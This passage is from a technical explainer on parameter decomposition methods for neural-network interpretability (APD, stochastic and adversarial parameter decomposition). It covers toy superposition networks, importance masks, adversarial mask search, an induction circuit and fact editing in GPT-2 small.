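To test whether the noise only helped training find a good solution that would also work without noise, the researchers trained a network with the mixing matrix and then continued its training on the clean task. Its loss went straight back to the baseline. If the network had learned a way to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons, it should have kept its advantage.

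The weights also support this conclusion, since the directions that the neurons read and write lie mostly in the 50 dimensions that $I+M$ stretches most. The researchers also built a network by hand, deriving its weights from the mixing matrix alone, and it too beat the baseline. But it did not match the trained network's loss, and its weights were less sparse, so they did not consider the trained network fully explained.

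A rough estimate helps to explain why extra noise makes the task easier. Suppose one input is present and it is positive, so the target is that input multiplied by a column of $I+M$. Fifty neurons can reproduce at most 50 dimensions of this target. Without mixing, all directions matter equally, and the network misses half. With mixing, some directions become more important than others, so the network can keep the 50 largest and leave out only the smaller ones. If the input is negative and all the neurons are off, the error is just the mixing term. For a symmetric random $M$, adding these errors gives

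$$\text{loss}\approx 0.083-1.4\,\sigma+25\,\sigma^2 .$$

This estimate starts at the baseline, falls to a minimum of 0.063 at $\sigma=0.028$, and then rises, much like the measured loss. It also implies that the MLP supplies each ReLU at about 62% of its proper strength. This is close to what Braun and colleagues observed, an output of 1.6, with 1 coming from the residual stream and 0.6 from the MLP. The calculation assumes, as an idealisation, that neurons respond linearly to every positive input, but it shows how a network can treat 100 functions equally without computing them efficiently.

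The study also resolved the puzzle about sparsity. Networks trained on sparse inputs learned the solution described here, while those trained on dense inputs, with each feature present at least 20% of the time, learned a different one. The dense solution computes about half the functions with one neuron each and approximates the rest with a constant offset. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on. Each solution beat the baseline in its own range of sparsity, so performance seemed to depend less on sparsity than it does.

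### How much this weakens the case for APD

The finding concerns why the target network has the weights it does, and APD can decompose a network regardless of the reason. The half-removal test compared the damaged network's outputs with the target network's, so noise in the training labels does not affect the result. The problem also does not affect the toy model of superposition, which has no such residual stream and really does store more features than it has dimensions.

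APD loses its evidence that it can separate computations in superposition. Braun and colleagues had inferred the 100 true mechanisms from the task, but if the network mainly passes a 50-dimensional part of its input through to the output, there may not be 100 separate computations to find.

The half of the 100-part answer that covers the weights from the inputs to the neurons is still sound. These weights have one column for each input, and a column has no effect when its input is zero, so they can be split into 100 rank-one pieces, each needed only when its own input is present. But this works for any network with sparse inputs, so we learn little from it about how the network computes.

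APD's split of the output weights is more doubtful, because every input may need the whole output matrix in the sparse solution. Bushnaq and colleagues later concluded that APD should have kept the matrix whole, though the half-removal test had not exposed the mistake.

The study examined only the one-layer network. The two-layer version uses the same kind of embedding and the same labels, so its MLPs also have a mixing term to correct. The two-layer result still shows that one component can include weights from two layers, but as evidence about superposition it has the same weakness as the one-layer result.

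### A network that does compute in superposition

Removing the residual connection is not enough to fix the test, because the network then learns the baseline solution. In July 2026, *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* reported that the test does work when training penalises the fourth power of each error instead of its square. The network again has 100 inputs and 50 neurons.

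The two losses differ in how they treat large errors. Suppose a network can either compute one function perfectly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.7. The squared errors add up to nearly the same total, 1 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.48, so the fourth-power loss strongly favours spreading the error. With every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Under the fourth-power loss, the baseline's error was about 28 times as high as the trained network's. The mixing matrix is zero here, so it cannot explain the gain.

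The researchers also worked out most of how this network operates. Each function uses five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves ten to twelve functions. The output weights map each set of active neurons to its function. When the researchers moved one function's neuron values onto another function's neurons, the second function's output became the largest in every case they tried. The arrangement resembles the one in the packing theory, in which each small neuron has several copies and different circuits share neurons.

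Once the set of neurons for each function is known, three numbers describe most of the network: one input weight for neurons in a function's set, one for neurons outside it, and an overall scale for the output weights. The loss of a network rebuilt from these numbers and sets is 1.13 times that of the trained network. Sets designed by hand to overlap as little as possible work about as well. The remaining difference from the trained network comes from variations in individual weights, which the researchers only partly understand.

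This provides the kind of test for parameter decomposition that compressed computation was meant to provide. The researchers plan to test APD and its stochastic successor on the network, but their paper does not report any results from these tests. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues credit APD with recovering the known mechanisms in its toy settings. They add that no one has tested whether parameter decomposition can separate a circuit's logic from interference in a network where the interference is known.

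## How stochastic parameter decomposition learns which components can be removed

Braun and colleagues removed random halves of their components only after training, to check APD's results. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) makes random removal part of training. Stefan Heimersheim first suggested training on an early form of this test, and Bushnaq and colleagues published the resulting method in June 2025. SPD has the same aims as APD but differs in how it stores the components and how it determines which ones are needed for a given input.

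### Rank-one pieces of single matrices

An APD component has an entry for every weight in the network. SPD instead splits each weight matrix $W^l$ into rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

$$W^l\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}u^l_c\,(v^l_c)^\top .$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction and writes one direction in a single matrix. The number of subcomponents per matrix, $C$, can exceed the matrix's rank and even its number of rows or columns, which allows the decomposition to represent computations in superposition.

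This saves a lot of memory. The one-layer network with 100 functions has two matrices of 50,000 weights each, so APD's 130 full-sized components have 13 million entries between them. SPD used 100 subcomponents per matrix, each described by 1,050 numbers, for a total of 210,000.

A mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several layers appears as several subcomponents that are needed for the same inputs. These subcomponents then have to be grouped into a full component. The right groups were obvious in the toy networks, so Bushnaq and colleagues did not need a grouping procedure, but a later version of the method includes one.

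### Causal importance and random masks

On each input $x$, every subcomponent has a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay in full, and 0 means that SPD may remove any fraction of it. In general, SPD may multiply the subcomponent by any mask $m$ between $g$ and 1. To draw one, it picks a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and sets

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r .$$

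SPD draws a separate random number $r$ for each subcomponent, multiplies each subcomponent by its mask and runs the network with the resulting weights. The output should match the target network's for every possible choice of the random numbers. This requirement comes from the strict definition of an unneeded component at the beginning of the report. SPD approximates the requirement by sampling new random numbers at each training step.

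As an example of what the masks do, suppose only the third feature is present in the pentagon network, at full strength. Three of the output matrix's subcomponents read the third, fourth and first arrows. Each output is the masked reading minus 0.31, or zero if that is negative. Partway through training, the third subcomponent's importance might still be too low, at 0.5.

| Arrow read | Reading | $g$ | $r$ | Mask | Output | Target output |
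|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Fourth | 0.31 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| First | −0.81 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The masks on the first and fourth subcomponents make no difference, because the ReLU gives zero for any mask between 0 and 1, so their importance can stay at zero. The third output is 0.3 too low, and the only way to guarantee the right output is to raise the third subcomponent's importance to 1, which forces its mask to 1.

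### Predicting importance

Measuring each subcomponent's importance directly would take far too many runs, so SPD trains a small network to predict it. In the toy experiments, each subcomponent has its own tiny MLP. Its only input is the number $v^\top a$, which measures how strongly the subcomponent's direction is present in $a$, the activation vector entering the matrix. Most of these MLPs have 16 hidden neurons and 49 parameters. A hard sigmoid then sets negative outputs to 0 and outputs above 1 to 1.

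The MLPs are trained together with the subcomponents. Since the mask is a simple formula in $g$, gradients from the output error flow through it and raise the importance of any subcomponent whose removal increased that error.

In a larger network, a number describing one direction may not be enough to predict a subcomponent's importance. That importance can depend on what other subcomponents do, including those in later layers, and an MLP without this information has to predict a high importance whenever the subcomponent might matter. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore expected other networks to need more elaborate predictors. They consider this less risky than giving a sparse autoencoder an elaborate encoder, which might detect "features" that the model doesn't represent in any usable form.

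Importance also differs slightly from causal dependence. Some networks compensate when a part is missing, so removing one important subcomponent may not change the output. For example, if either of two subcomponents can do a job alone, SPD has to keep at least one of them, even though the network could still do the job with either one removed.

### Why the masks have to be random

Setting every mask equal to $g$ would be simpler and would remove as much as the predictions allow, but the predictor could then perform part of the network's computation by selecting which components to switch on.

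Consider a pentagon network with an extra identity matrix in the middle, which passes the two hidden activations on unchanged. The correct decomposition has two subcomponents, and every input with a feature needs at least one of them and usually both. An incorrect decomposition can use fewer active subcomponents. It has five subcomponents, $u_c u_c^\top$, one for each unit-length arrow $u_c$. If only the third feature is present, the predictor switches on the third subcomponent, which maps the third arrow to itself, so the output is right with just one active subcomponent. The five subcomponents add up to 2.5 times the identity, but filler subcomponents that add up to −1.5 times the identity can correct the total, and the predictor never has to switch them on.

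The trick fails under random masks because they partly switch on the filler and the other four pieces. If the filler consists of two rank-one pieces, the typical error in the hidden activations is about 0.56, compared with an arrow of length one. The correct decomposition has no error because both its subcomponents have an importance of 1.

The same problem arises in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) report that a decomposition can easily reach almost perfect outputs with masks equal to the importances if training rewards this directly. They don't regard this as evidence that the decomposition has captured more of the original computation.

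### The four losses

SPD minimises the sum

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}}+\beta_3\sum_{l,c}\big(g^l_c(x)\big)^p .$$

The faithfulness loss is the same as in APD. The stochastic loss measures how much the output changes when SPD masks every matrix at once. Because this signal is noisy, SPD also uses a layerwise loss, which averages the output errors from masking only one matrix at a time. The stochastic and layerwise losses use either the squared error or the KL divergence, and one random draw of masks per step was enough.

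The last term penalises importance. Without it, the predictor could give every subcomponent an importance of 1 on every input, which would reproduce the target network perfectly but wouldn't show which subcomponents can be removed.

In the pentagon example, the average squared error on the third output is $(1-g)^2/3$ once $g$ is above 0.31. The penalty for this network had $p=1$ and a coefficient of 0.003. If we count only this one squared error, its gradient balances the penalty's when $2(1-g)/3=0.003$, which gives an importance of about 0.996. The first and fourth subcomponents cause no error at any mask value, so the penalty reduces their importance to zero.

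Most of the toy experiments used $p=2$, which would be a poor choice for a sparse autoencoder. Splitting one latent of strength 1 into two of strength 0.5 would reduce a squared penalty from 1 to 0.5, so training would encourage pointless splitting. In SPD, splitting a needed subcomponent in two raises the penalty from 1 to 2, because the output still needs both halves in full and each therefore has an importance of 1.

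### What happened to top-k, attributions and shrinkage

In SPD, the researcher sets $\beta_3$ rather than the number of active subcomponents, so the number needed can vary from one input to the next. In an idealised case with perfect precision, no sampling noise and no interference from inactive mechanisms, any positive $\beta_3$ would favour the correct decomposition. Real networks do have interference, so the choice of $\beta_3$ still matters, but Bushnaq and colleagues found SPD much less sensitive to $\beta_3$ than APD is to $k$.

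SPD also trains more smoothly than APD. APD's sparse pass sends gradients only through the components it selects, and a small change in ranking could switch a component on or off. SPD's random masks are almost never exactly zero, so even a subcomponent that SPD scores as irrelevant takes part in the forward pass and receives gradients.

SPD does not need gradient attributions because it changes the weights and measures the effect. It also avoids the separate backward pass that attributions required for every output.

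APD's simplicity loss penalised the singular values of components, which made the components too small. SPD doesn't need this loss because each subcomponent already has rank one, and it penalises the importances rather than the size of the weights. This shrinks the importances slightly. An importance of 0.95 lets SPD remove up to 5% of a subcomponent on that input, but the subcomponent's weights stay at full size, so other subcomponents don't have to make up for a missing part.

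The layerwise loss takes a lot of compute because it needs a separate run for every matrix. With one draw of masks, a training step takes one run of the target network, one with all matrices masked, and one per matrix. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in 2026 has 24 decomposed matrices, so each step would take 26 runs. They replaced both output losses with one loss that needs only a single masked run, in which a random subset of the matrices is masked.

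Like APD, SPD favours mechanisms that fit in one layer, because a mechanism spread over two layers needs at least two subcomponents. Goodfire's summary, *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, adds that results were still fairly sensitive to the settings and that the method needed a nontrivial amount of compute, though possibly an amount competitive with sparse autoencoders.

For networks whose mechanisms are unknown, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest several ways to check the settings. On most inputs, some importances should be 1, and if they are not, $\beta_3$ is probably too high. The output errors should be no larger than interference between mechanisms could plausibly cause. One could also insert a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix in a language model, and check whether SPD recovers it as a single block.

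### Results on the toy networks

The table compares the two methods on the toy models of superposition, using the previous section's scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Network | Cosine, APD | Cosine, SPD | Length ratio, APD | Length ratio, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
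| 5 features, with identity matrix | – | 1.000 | – | 0.992 |
| 40 features, with identity matrix | – | 1.000 | – | 1.031 |

The shrinkage almost disappears with SPD. In the pentagon network, SPD started with 20 subcomponents for the first matrix and reduced 15 of them to nearly zero. Different random starting points gave similar results.

The networks with an identity matrix are the more interesting test because APD could not decompose them. They contain a mechanism that doesn't belong to any one feature, which Filan had found missing from the earlier experiments. In the smaller network, SPD found five subcomponents for the arrows and two that add up to the identity matrix. The individual directions of those two are arbitrary, because many pairs have the same sum, but almost all inputs with a feature need both. SPD used only two of the 20 subcomponents available for the identity matrix, so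 having spare subcomponents did not make it split the operation further.

On the one-layer network with 100 functions, SPD divided the input weights into 100 subcomponents, one per function. They used the same neurons as the target network with almost the same strengths and, unlike some of APD's components, did not mix functions. However, SPD started with exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix, the number needed to divide the input weights correctly. SPD divided the output matrix into 50 subcomponents that were active together, which amounts to one component of rank 50.

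The larger versions are better evidence that SPD can discard spare subcomponents, because it started with 400 subcomponents for the two-layer network and 500 for the three-layer one. The three-layer network, which APD had struggled with, computes 102 functions with 17 neurons in each layer. SPD found one component per function, spread over the input matrices of all three layers, and a single rank-51 component for the output matrices. To do this, it needed larger importance predictors, with 128 hidden neurons each.

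The results for these deeper networks depended on the random starting point. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents also contributed slightly too strongly to their functions, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not know why. Doubts about whether such networks really compute in superposition apply to these results as much as to APD's.

In the comments on Bushnaq and colleagues' post announcing the paper, a reader questioned whether SPD could ever find more useful subcomponents in a matrix than it has rows or columns, whichever is larger. A coauthor replied that it could, but acknowledged that none of the toy networks directly showed this. The pentagon's first matrix, for example, has rank two and five subcomponents, but it also has five columns. The coauthor had seen far more active subcomponents than rows or columns in a matrix from a tiny language model, but called that result very preliminary.

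The reader proposed a harder case, an MLP that recognises more pairs of words than the residual stream has dimensions. The author first guessed that the input matrix should split into one subcomponent per pair.

### An apparent case of splitting

One figure in the 2025 paper seemed to contradict the claim that parameter decomposition avoids splitting. It shows the one-layer network with 100 functions decomposed at several values of $\beta_3$. When $\beta_3$ was too low, several subcomponents of the input matrix were active for the same function. When it was too high, the output matrix split into about 100 subcomponents instead of 50, roughly one per function, and the importances fell well below 1.

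The second failure looks like a milder form of feature splitting, though it came from a stronger penalty rather than more subcomponents. It also resembles APD's decomposition of the output matrix. SPD's result that the matrix is a single block therefore seemed to depend on choosing the right $\beta_3$, although the high output errors suggested that the larger value was wrong.

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) traced most of this splitting to the sigmoid that produces the importances. An ordinary hard sigmoid is flat below zero, so small changes to a predictor's negative result have no effect, and the subcomponent may never become active again. To avoid this, SPD gave the sigmoid a slight slope below zero. For example, a raw result of −10 became an importance of −0.1, so the mask could range from −0.1 to 1.

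Bushnaq and colleagues reasoned that if removing a subcomponent does no harm, scaling it slightly below zero is usually harmless too. But a negative mask adds the subcomponent back with its sign reversed. They later found that negative masks made training unstable.

The corrected version sets the importance to exactly zero in the forward pass. During the backward pass, it treats the sigmoid as if it still had the small slope, but only when the gradient would raise the importance. An inactive subcomponent can therefore recover without receiving a negative mask. With this change, the splitting at high $\beta_3$ largely disappeared.

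### Finding an induction circuit

The original SPD paper's target networks all handled one input at a time. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended SPD to transformers, which process a sequence of tokens. An attention head uses three weight matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from the activations at each token position. It compares a position's query with the keys of the available positions to determine where to attend, then copies information from the values there.

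A predictor that processes each position separately can miss the context that makes a token important. In the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" is probably more relevant to "manager" than the first, but the predictor might not distinguish them. Christensen and Smith therefore added a small attention layer that gives the predictor information about the other tokens and their positions. On sequences of 1,024 tokens, this slowed training from 10 steps per second to 6.

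They also added a loss that sets every mask equal to its importance, because it gives a less noisy signal. On its own, this loss would allow the cheating described above, but they used it alongside the random masks, with half the weight in this experiment.

The first target was a transformer with two single-head attention layers and no MLPs. In each 64-token input, a special marker appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the network has to predict the token that followed the first marker. This requires an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. SPD had 100 subcomponents available for each matrix.

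| Matrix | Position where it is needed | Average active there | Different subcomponents used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 query | Token after the first marker | 1.00 | 1 |
| Layer 1 key | First marker | 1.00 | 1 |
| Layer 1 value | First marker | 1.00 | 1 |
| Layer 2 query | Final marker | 1.00 | 1 |
| Layer 2 key | Token after the first marker | 1.00 | 1 |
| Layer 2 value | Token after the first marker | 5.05 | 11 |

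The table matches the expected circuit. In the first layer, the token after the marker attends to the marker and picks up the information that it follows one. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies its identity. The second layer's value matrix probably needs more subcomponents because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The first layer's key subcomponent was also active at about 18% of other positions, where there was no other notable activity.

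Christensen and Smith found that the first layer attends to the preceding token by using its key matrix to align the representation of the token at position $n$ with the code for position $n+1$. When they removed the positional information from the following token's query, that token's attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

Keeping only the needed subcomponents left the network's final output almost unchanged, and SPD reached this accuracy with fewer pieces than a baseline that pruned the matrices' singular values. But the first layer's attention pattern did change, with a KL divergence of 0.385 from the original, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. Some of this change may be harmless, because a head with no active query or key subcomponents spreads its attention evenly, and most positions are irrelevant to the task. The training losses covered only the prediction at the final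 token, so they did not penalize changes to what the network computes for other positions' outputs.

### Two facts in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model correctly predicts the last word of each. They wanted to find the parts of the model that handle these sentences rather than decompose everything it does.

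With so little data, most of the weights are irrelevant, and SPD can use the spare subcomponents to build a mechanism that GPT-2 doesn't have. For example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could write the word "golf" directly, while others cancel them in the total. The result would be sparse and give the right outputs without describing how GPT-2 finds the answer. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith put most of the weight on losses computed with only a random subset of layers replaced at each step. A shortcut in the last layer is then missing from some steps, and in others it may clash with the original layers around it.

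The decomposition used 96 active subcomponents in total, which the researchers describe as a 99% reduction in size. They caution against comparing this with pruning methods, because a head without active query or key subcomponents still moves information by spreading its attention evenly. They used a predictor that sees each position separately, which is simpler than the attention-based one they had designed for sequences.

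Three subcomponents in the first MLP layer stood out. Two were active only on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Smith edited the original weights. If a subcomponent reads direction $v$ and writes direction $u$, both scaled to length one, the edit for a single subcomponent is

$$W\leftarrow W-(u^\top W v)\,u v^\top .$$

This removes the matrix's whole connection from $v$ to $u$. The probability of the correct sport fell sharply for the targeted athlete and changed little for the other. For Bryant, the edit worked best when it suppressed both directions, perhaps because "Kobe" alone suggests basketball, while "Tiger" usually isn't a person's name. The effect on 100 other facts was also much smaller.

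The edit tests the directions more than the subcomponents themselves, because the formula also removes any contributions other subcomponents make to the connection from $v$ to $u$. It also isn't clear how specific the directions are. Suppressing a direction on the token "Bryant" might remove much of what the layer supplies about Kobe Bryant, including facts unrelated to sport, and two training sentences about sport can't distinguish this from removing only the facts about sport. Christensen and Smith did find that the edit left the reverse association intact, since the model still named Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete.

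They suggest that some facts originate in the first MLP layer, whereas earlier work had pointed to layers nearer the middle of the model. In the Bryant example, they could delete the entire layer where an edit would work best without losing the fact, so a good place to edit a fact need not be where the model stores it. The first layer is harder to test this way because deleting it reduces the probability of "basketball" to zero but also breaks the model in general.

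Christensen and Smith describe their evaluation as qualitative and specific to these tasks. Bushnaq and colleagues noted in 2026 that no application of SPD had yet measured whether a model's output is preserved under the most damaging permitted removals, which random masks are unlikely to sample.

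## How adversarial parameter decomposition tests components against the worst removals

Random masks measure the average effect of removing unimportant subcomponents, but mechanistic faithfulness requires every permitted removal to be harmless. Bushnaq and colleagues found that training on random masks alone produced decompositions in which some permitted removals made the model's predictions worse than random. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore searches for the most damaging masks and trains the decomposition to withstand them. They abbreviate it as VPD because APD already stands for attribution-based parameter decomposition.

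### Removals that cancel

Suppose that, on some input, component A raises one of a network's outputs by 3 and component B lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes all the components labeled unimportant at once would pass even if A and B were among them. But removing only A lowers the output by 3, and removing only B raises it by 3, so both are important on this input under the strict definition.

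Random masks would expose this pair quickly. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the masks, the output changes by $3(m_A-m_B)$, which is typically about 1.2. Random masks are much worse at exposing many small cancellations. With 100 such pairs, each with effects of +0.1 and −0.1, random masks typically change the output by 0.4, because most of the errors cancel. Keeping every positive effect and removing every negative one changes the output by 10, but random sampling would almost never find that combination.

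*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) shows how misleading a single large removal can be in a different kind of model, small transformers trained to have mostly zero weights. It examines a pruning procedure that searches for the few nodes a task needs. The procedure sets all the other nodes to zero and rewards good performance by those that remain. The author applied the procedure to a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "when" if it began with a female name and "is" if it began with a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" took around 10 nodes.

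The model had presumably never learned the nonsense rule. In the comments, a parameter decomposition researcher explained that pruning could produce it anyway, because in a large network one can choose removals that each have an effect and combine to give almost any desired output. Some nodes also changed function after pruning. One responded to male names in the original model and to female names in the pruned one.

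### A lookup table that passes the weak test

The lookup table described earlier is an extreme case of this problem. Each invented component is important only on its own training example, and the leftover component is never important, so the decomposition passes a test that removes all the unimportant components at once. Yet one can build the invented components from the outputs alone, without looking inside the network, and they would not help with new inputs.

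A network with a single weight of 2, which doubles its input, shows what goes wrong. With three training examples, the lookup table has three components of weight 2 and a leftover of weight −4. On the first example, the first component alone gives the right answer. But the definition also allows the second component to stay, which makes the weight 4 and the output twice what it should be. Depending on the masks, the total weight on this example can be anything from −2 to 6.

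Random masks would also rule out this crude table, since they would typically change the weight by about 1.4. The table replaces the target's one general mechanism with three copies, each supposedly used for a different input. The masks prevent this because a copy with a weight of 2 would contribute on the other examples too.

### Searching for the worst masks

VPD keeps SPD's masks, in which a number between 0 and 1, which Bushnaq and colleagues call the source, sets how far each mask moves from the causal importance $g$ towards 1. SPD draws every source at random. VPD also uses an adversary, a second optimisation procedure that adjusts the sources to make the output error as large as possible. If a subcomponent has an importance of 1, its mask is 1 whatever the source, so the adversary cannot change it.

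The procedure, projected gradient ascent, calculates how the error would change with each source, moves every source in the direction that increases the error, and then resets any source below 0 to 0 and any source above 1 to 1.

For the cancelling pair, the adversarial search takes two steps. Suppose both importances are 0, so the masks equal the sources. Let the error be the squared change in the output, $9(m_A-m_B)^2$, and let the step size be 0.1.

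| | Mask on A | Mask on B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| After one step | 0.78 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| After two steps | 1.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |

Training then adjusts the decomposition to reduce this error. It can raise the importances of A and B to 1, which increases the minimality penalty. It can also change the subcomponents so that they no longer contain two large effects that cancel. This second solution adds less to the loss if the target network has no such pair.

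A thorough search at every training step would be too slow, so VPD carries its sources over from one batch of text to the next. The main run used batches of 64 texts, each 512 tokens long. Every subcomponent had a separate source at every position in every text, about 1.3 billion in total. The search updated them three times per training step.

Keeping the sources between training steps also stops the search from adapting fully to one text. Each update moves a source by roughly 0.01, the learning rate, so moving it from 0 to 1 takes about 100 updates, spread over around 30 training steps that each use new text. Masks that stay damaging over those steps probably exploit a flaw that appears on many inputs.

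With this saving, the decomposition could trap the sources where they do little damage, making the training loss misleadingly low. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues start a new search on each batch and run it for more steps. They treat the resulting error as the most important sign of a good decomposition.

They also trained a control decomposition without the adversarial loss, keeping everything else the same. Its predictions were worse, especially when the sources were small and the masks therefore removed most of each unimportant subcomponent.

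Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried adding VPD's ablation losses to their own method for larger models, but left them out because the effects were mixed or negative. They also argue that judging a deep model's weights mainly by the model's final output gives a weak training signal, and they train each matrix's components to reproduce that matrix's own output.

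### The leftover component and the five losses

SPD's subcomponents add up only approximately to the target's weights. VPD closes the gap by definition. For each matrix $W^l$, it adds a delta component,

$$\Delta^l=W^l-\sum_c u^l_c\,(v^l_c)^\top ,$$

which contains whatever the subcomponents have missed. Its importance is always 0, so both the random masks and the adversary may remove any part of it. If it contained something the model needed, some of those removals would change the output.

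The delta component can have any rank, which makes it a convenient place to hide computation that the subcomponents fail to explain. The masks should prevent this, but they are imperfect, so VPD also penalises the component's size. The full loss has five terms:

| Loss | What training reduces | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Output error under the worst masks found | 0.5 |
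| Stochastic reconstruction | Output error under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | The importances | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | The importances of often-needed subcomponents, with extra weight | 0.0001 |
| Delta penalty | Mean squared size of the leftover weights | 10,000,000 |

Both reconstruction losses measure the KL divergence from the target model's predictions. The stochastic loss is still useful because it prevents training from stalling early on and from fitting the worst removals at the expense of ordinary ones.

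The importance minimality loss is SPD's penalty on the importances, but with the power $p$ falling from 2 to 0.4 during training. The penalty on an importance of 0.1 is therefore 0.01 at the start and about 0.4 at the end. The weaker penalty early on makes optimisation easier, and the stronger one later pushes small importances to zero.

At the end of the main run, the leftover was typically only about 0.0015 per weight, but the delta penalty's coefficient is so large that this term made up around 24 of the total loss of 24.6. The total loss is therefore a poor guide to quality, so Bushnaq and colleagues instead track the error under adversarial masks and the number of subcomponents needed per token. The importance minimality coefficient and the learning rates for the decomposition and the adversary usually need the most tuning.

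VPD uses one transformer to predict all the importances. The transformer reads the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices and can look at both earlier and later tokens. Its layer sizes imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the target model. A predictor this large could easily do part of the target's computation by choosing which pieces to switch on, so the decomposition needs a demanding test.

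Like APD, VPD can separate two circuits only if some inputs need one without the other. In a reply to a reader of Bushnaq and colleagues' announcement, one author acknowledged that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if all of them were in use on every token.

### Why rank one is not always simple

SPD relied on the rank-one limit to keep subcomponents simple. But several unrelated rank-one matrices can add up to another rank-one matrix, so a single subcomponent can contain more than one mechanism.

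The block construction in *Ping pong computation in superposition* provides a clean case. Take eight blocks of one neuron each, with a separate circuit for every ordered pair of blocks. The circuit from block $i$ to block $j$ uses the matrix $w_{ij}\,e_j e_i^\top$, where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The eight circuits that start in block $i$ add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{8}w_{ij}\,e_j e_i^\top=\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{8}w_{ij}\,e_j\Big)e_i^\top ,$$

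which is also a rank-one matrix. VPD could therefore describe all 64 circuits with eight subcomponents. Only one circuit runs at a time, so each input needs one subcomponent whether or not the circuits are merged. The importance minimality loss is the same in both cases and gives no reason to prefer the 64 separate pieces.

Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in language models. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed strongly along the direction the subcomponent reads and the other when they pointed the opposite way.

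The frequency minimality loss corrects for this by making each use of a subcomponent more expensive if VPD needs it often. If $N$ is the number of token positions in a batch, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c),\qquad s_c=\sum_{\text{positions}} g_c^{\,p} .$$

When the importances are all 0 or 1, $s_c$ is the number of positions that need subcomponent $c$. In a batch of 32,768 positions, each of the 64 circuits might run 512 times. A subcomponent that merges eight circuits would be needed 4,096 times, with a penalty of $\log_2 4097\approx12$ per use. Eight separate subcomponents would also be needed 4,096 times in total, but the penalty would be only $\log_2 513\approx9$ per use, so splitting lowers this loss by a quarter.

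A penalty that rewards rarely used pieces could easily cause feature splitting. In the network that doubles its input, the penalty would favour three copies of the weight, each reserved for one example. The masks prevent this because the copies interfere with one another. They still allow the 64 circuits to separate because the network already suppresses the circuits not running.

Bushnaq and colleagues chose the logarithm mostly by experiment, but they also offer an argument from description length. A small rounding error in a subcomponent's weights does damage every time the model uses that subcomponent. To keep the total damage below a fixed limit, a frequently used subcomponent must be written down more precisely. If the damage per use grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit for each number. The description then contains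 a term that grows like the number of uses times the logarithm of that number. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this is the best measure of simplicity.

### Grouping subcomponents

A mechanism can still be larger than one subcomponent. VPD therefore ends with an optional step that groups subcomponents, including those from different matrices, into full parameter components. It chooses groups by the description length that Braun and colleagues used for components, added up over a dataset:

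$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,(\log_2 k+\alpha r_i) .$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in group $i$, and $s_i$ is the number of positions where at least one of them is important. Merging groups leaves fewer groups to name, but it adds unnecessary description whenever only part of the merged group is needed.

The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. It usually picks one of the few mergers that give the shortest description, with some randomness so that an early choice does not lock in a bad result. It continues until one group is left, then goes back to the point where further mergers began to make the description longer.

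The setting $\alpha$ determines how often two subcomponents must occur together before they merge. If both are equally common and a fraction $q$ of the uses of one coincide with the other, merging them pays when

$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2} .$$

With 10,000 groups, an $\alpha$ of 6.6 merges pairs that coincide more than half the time, while an $\alpha$ of 60 requires them to coincide about 90% of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune this setting carefully, and they seldom used the groups because most subcomponents made sense individually.

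The procedure checks only which subcomponents are important at the same token position, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act on different tokens, such as the query and key of an induction circuit.

Grouping after training also makes the masking stricter than the definition requires. If A and B from the cancelling pair belong to one component, they should share a mask, and no value of that mask would change the output. But VPD masks them separately during training, so it has to treat both as important. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether this matters in practice. A future method could form the groups during training and use them to choose the masks.

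### Combining explanations of single inputs

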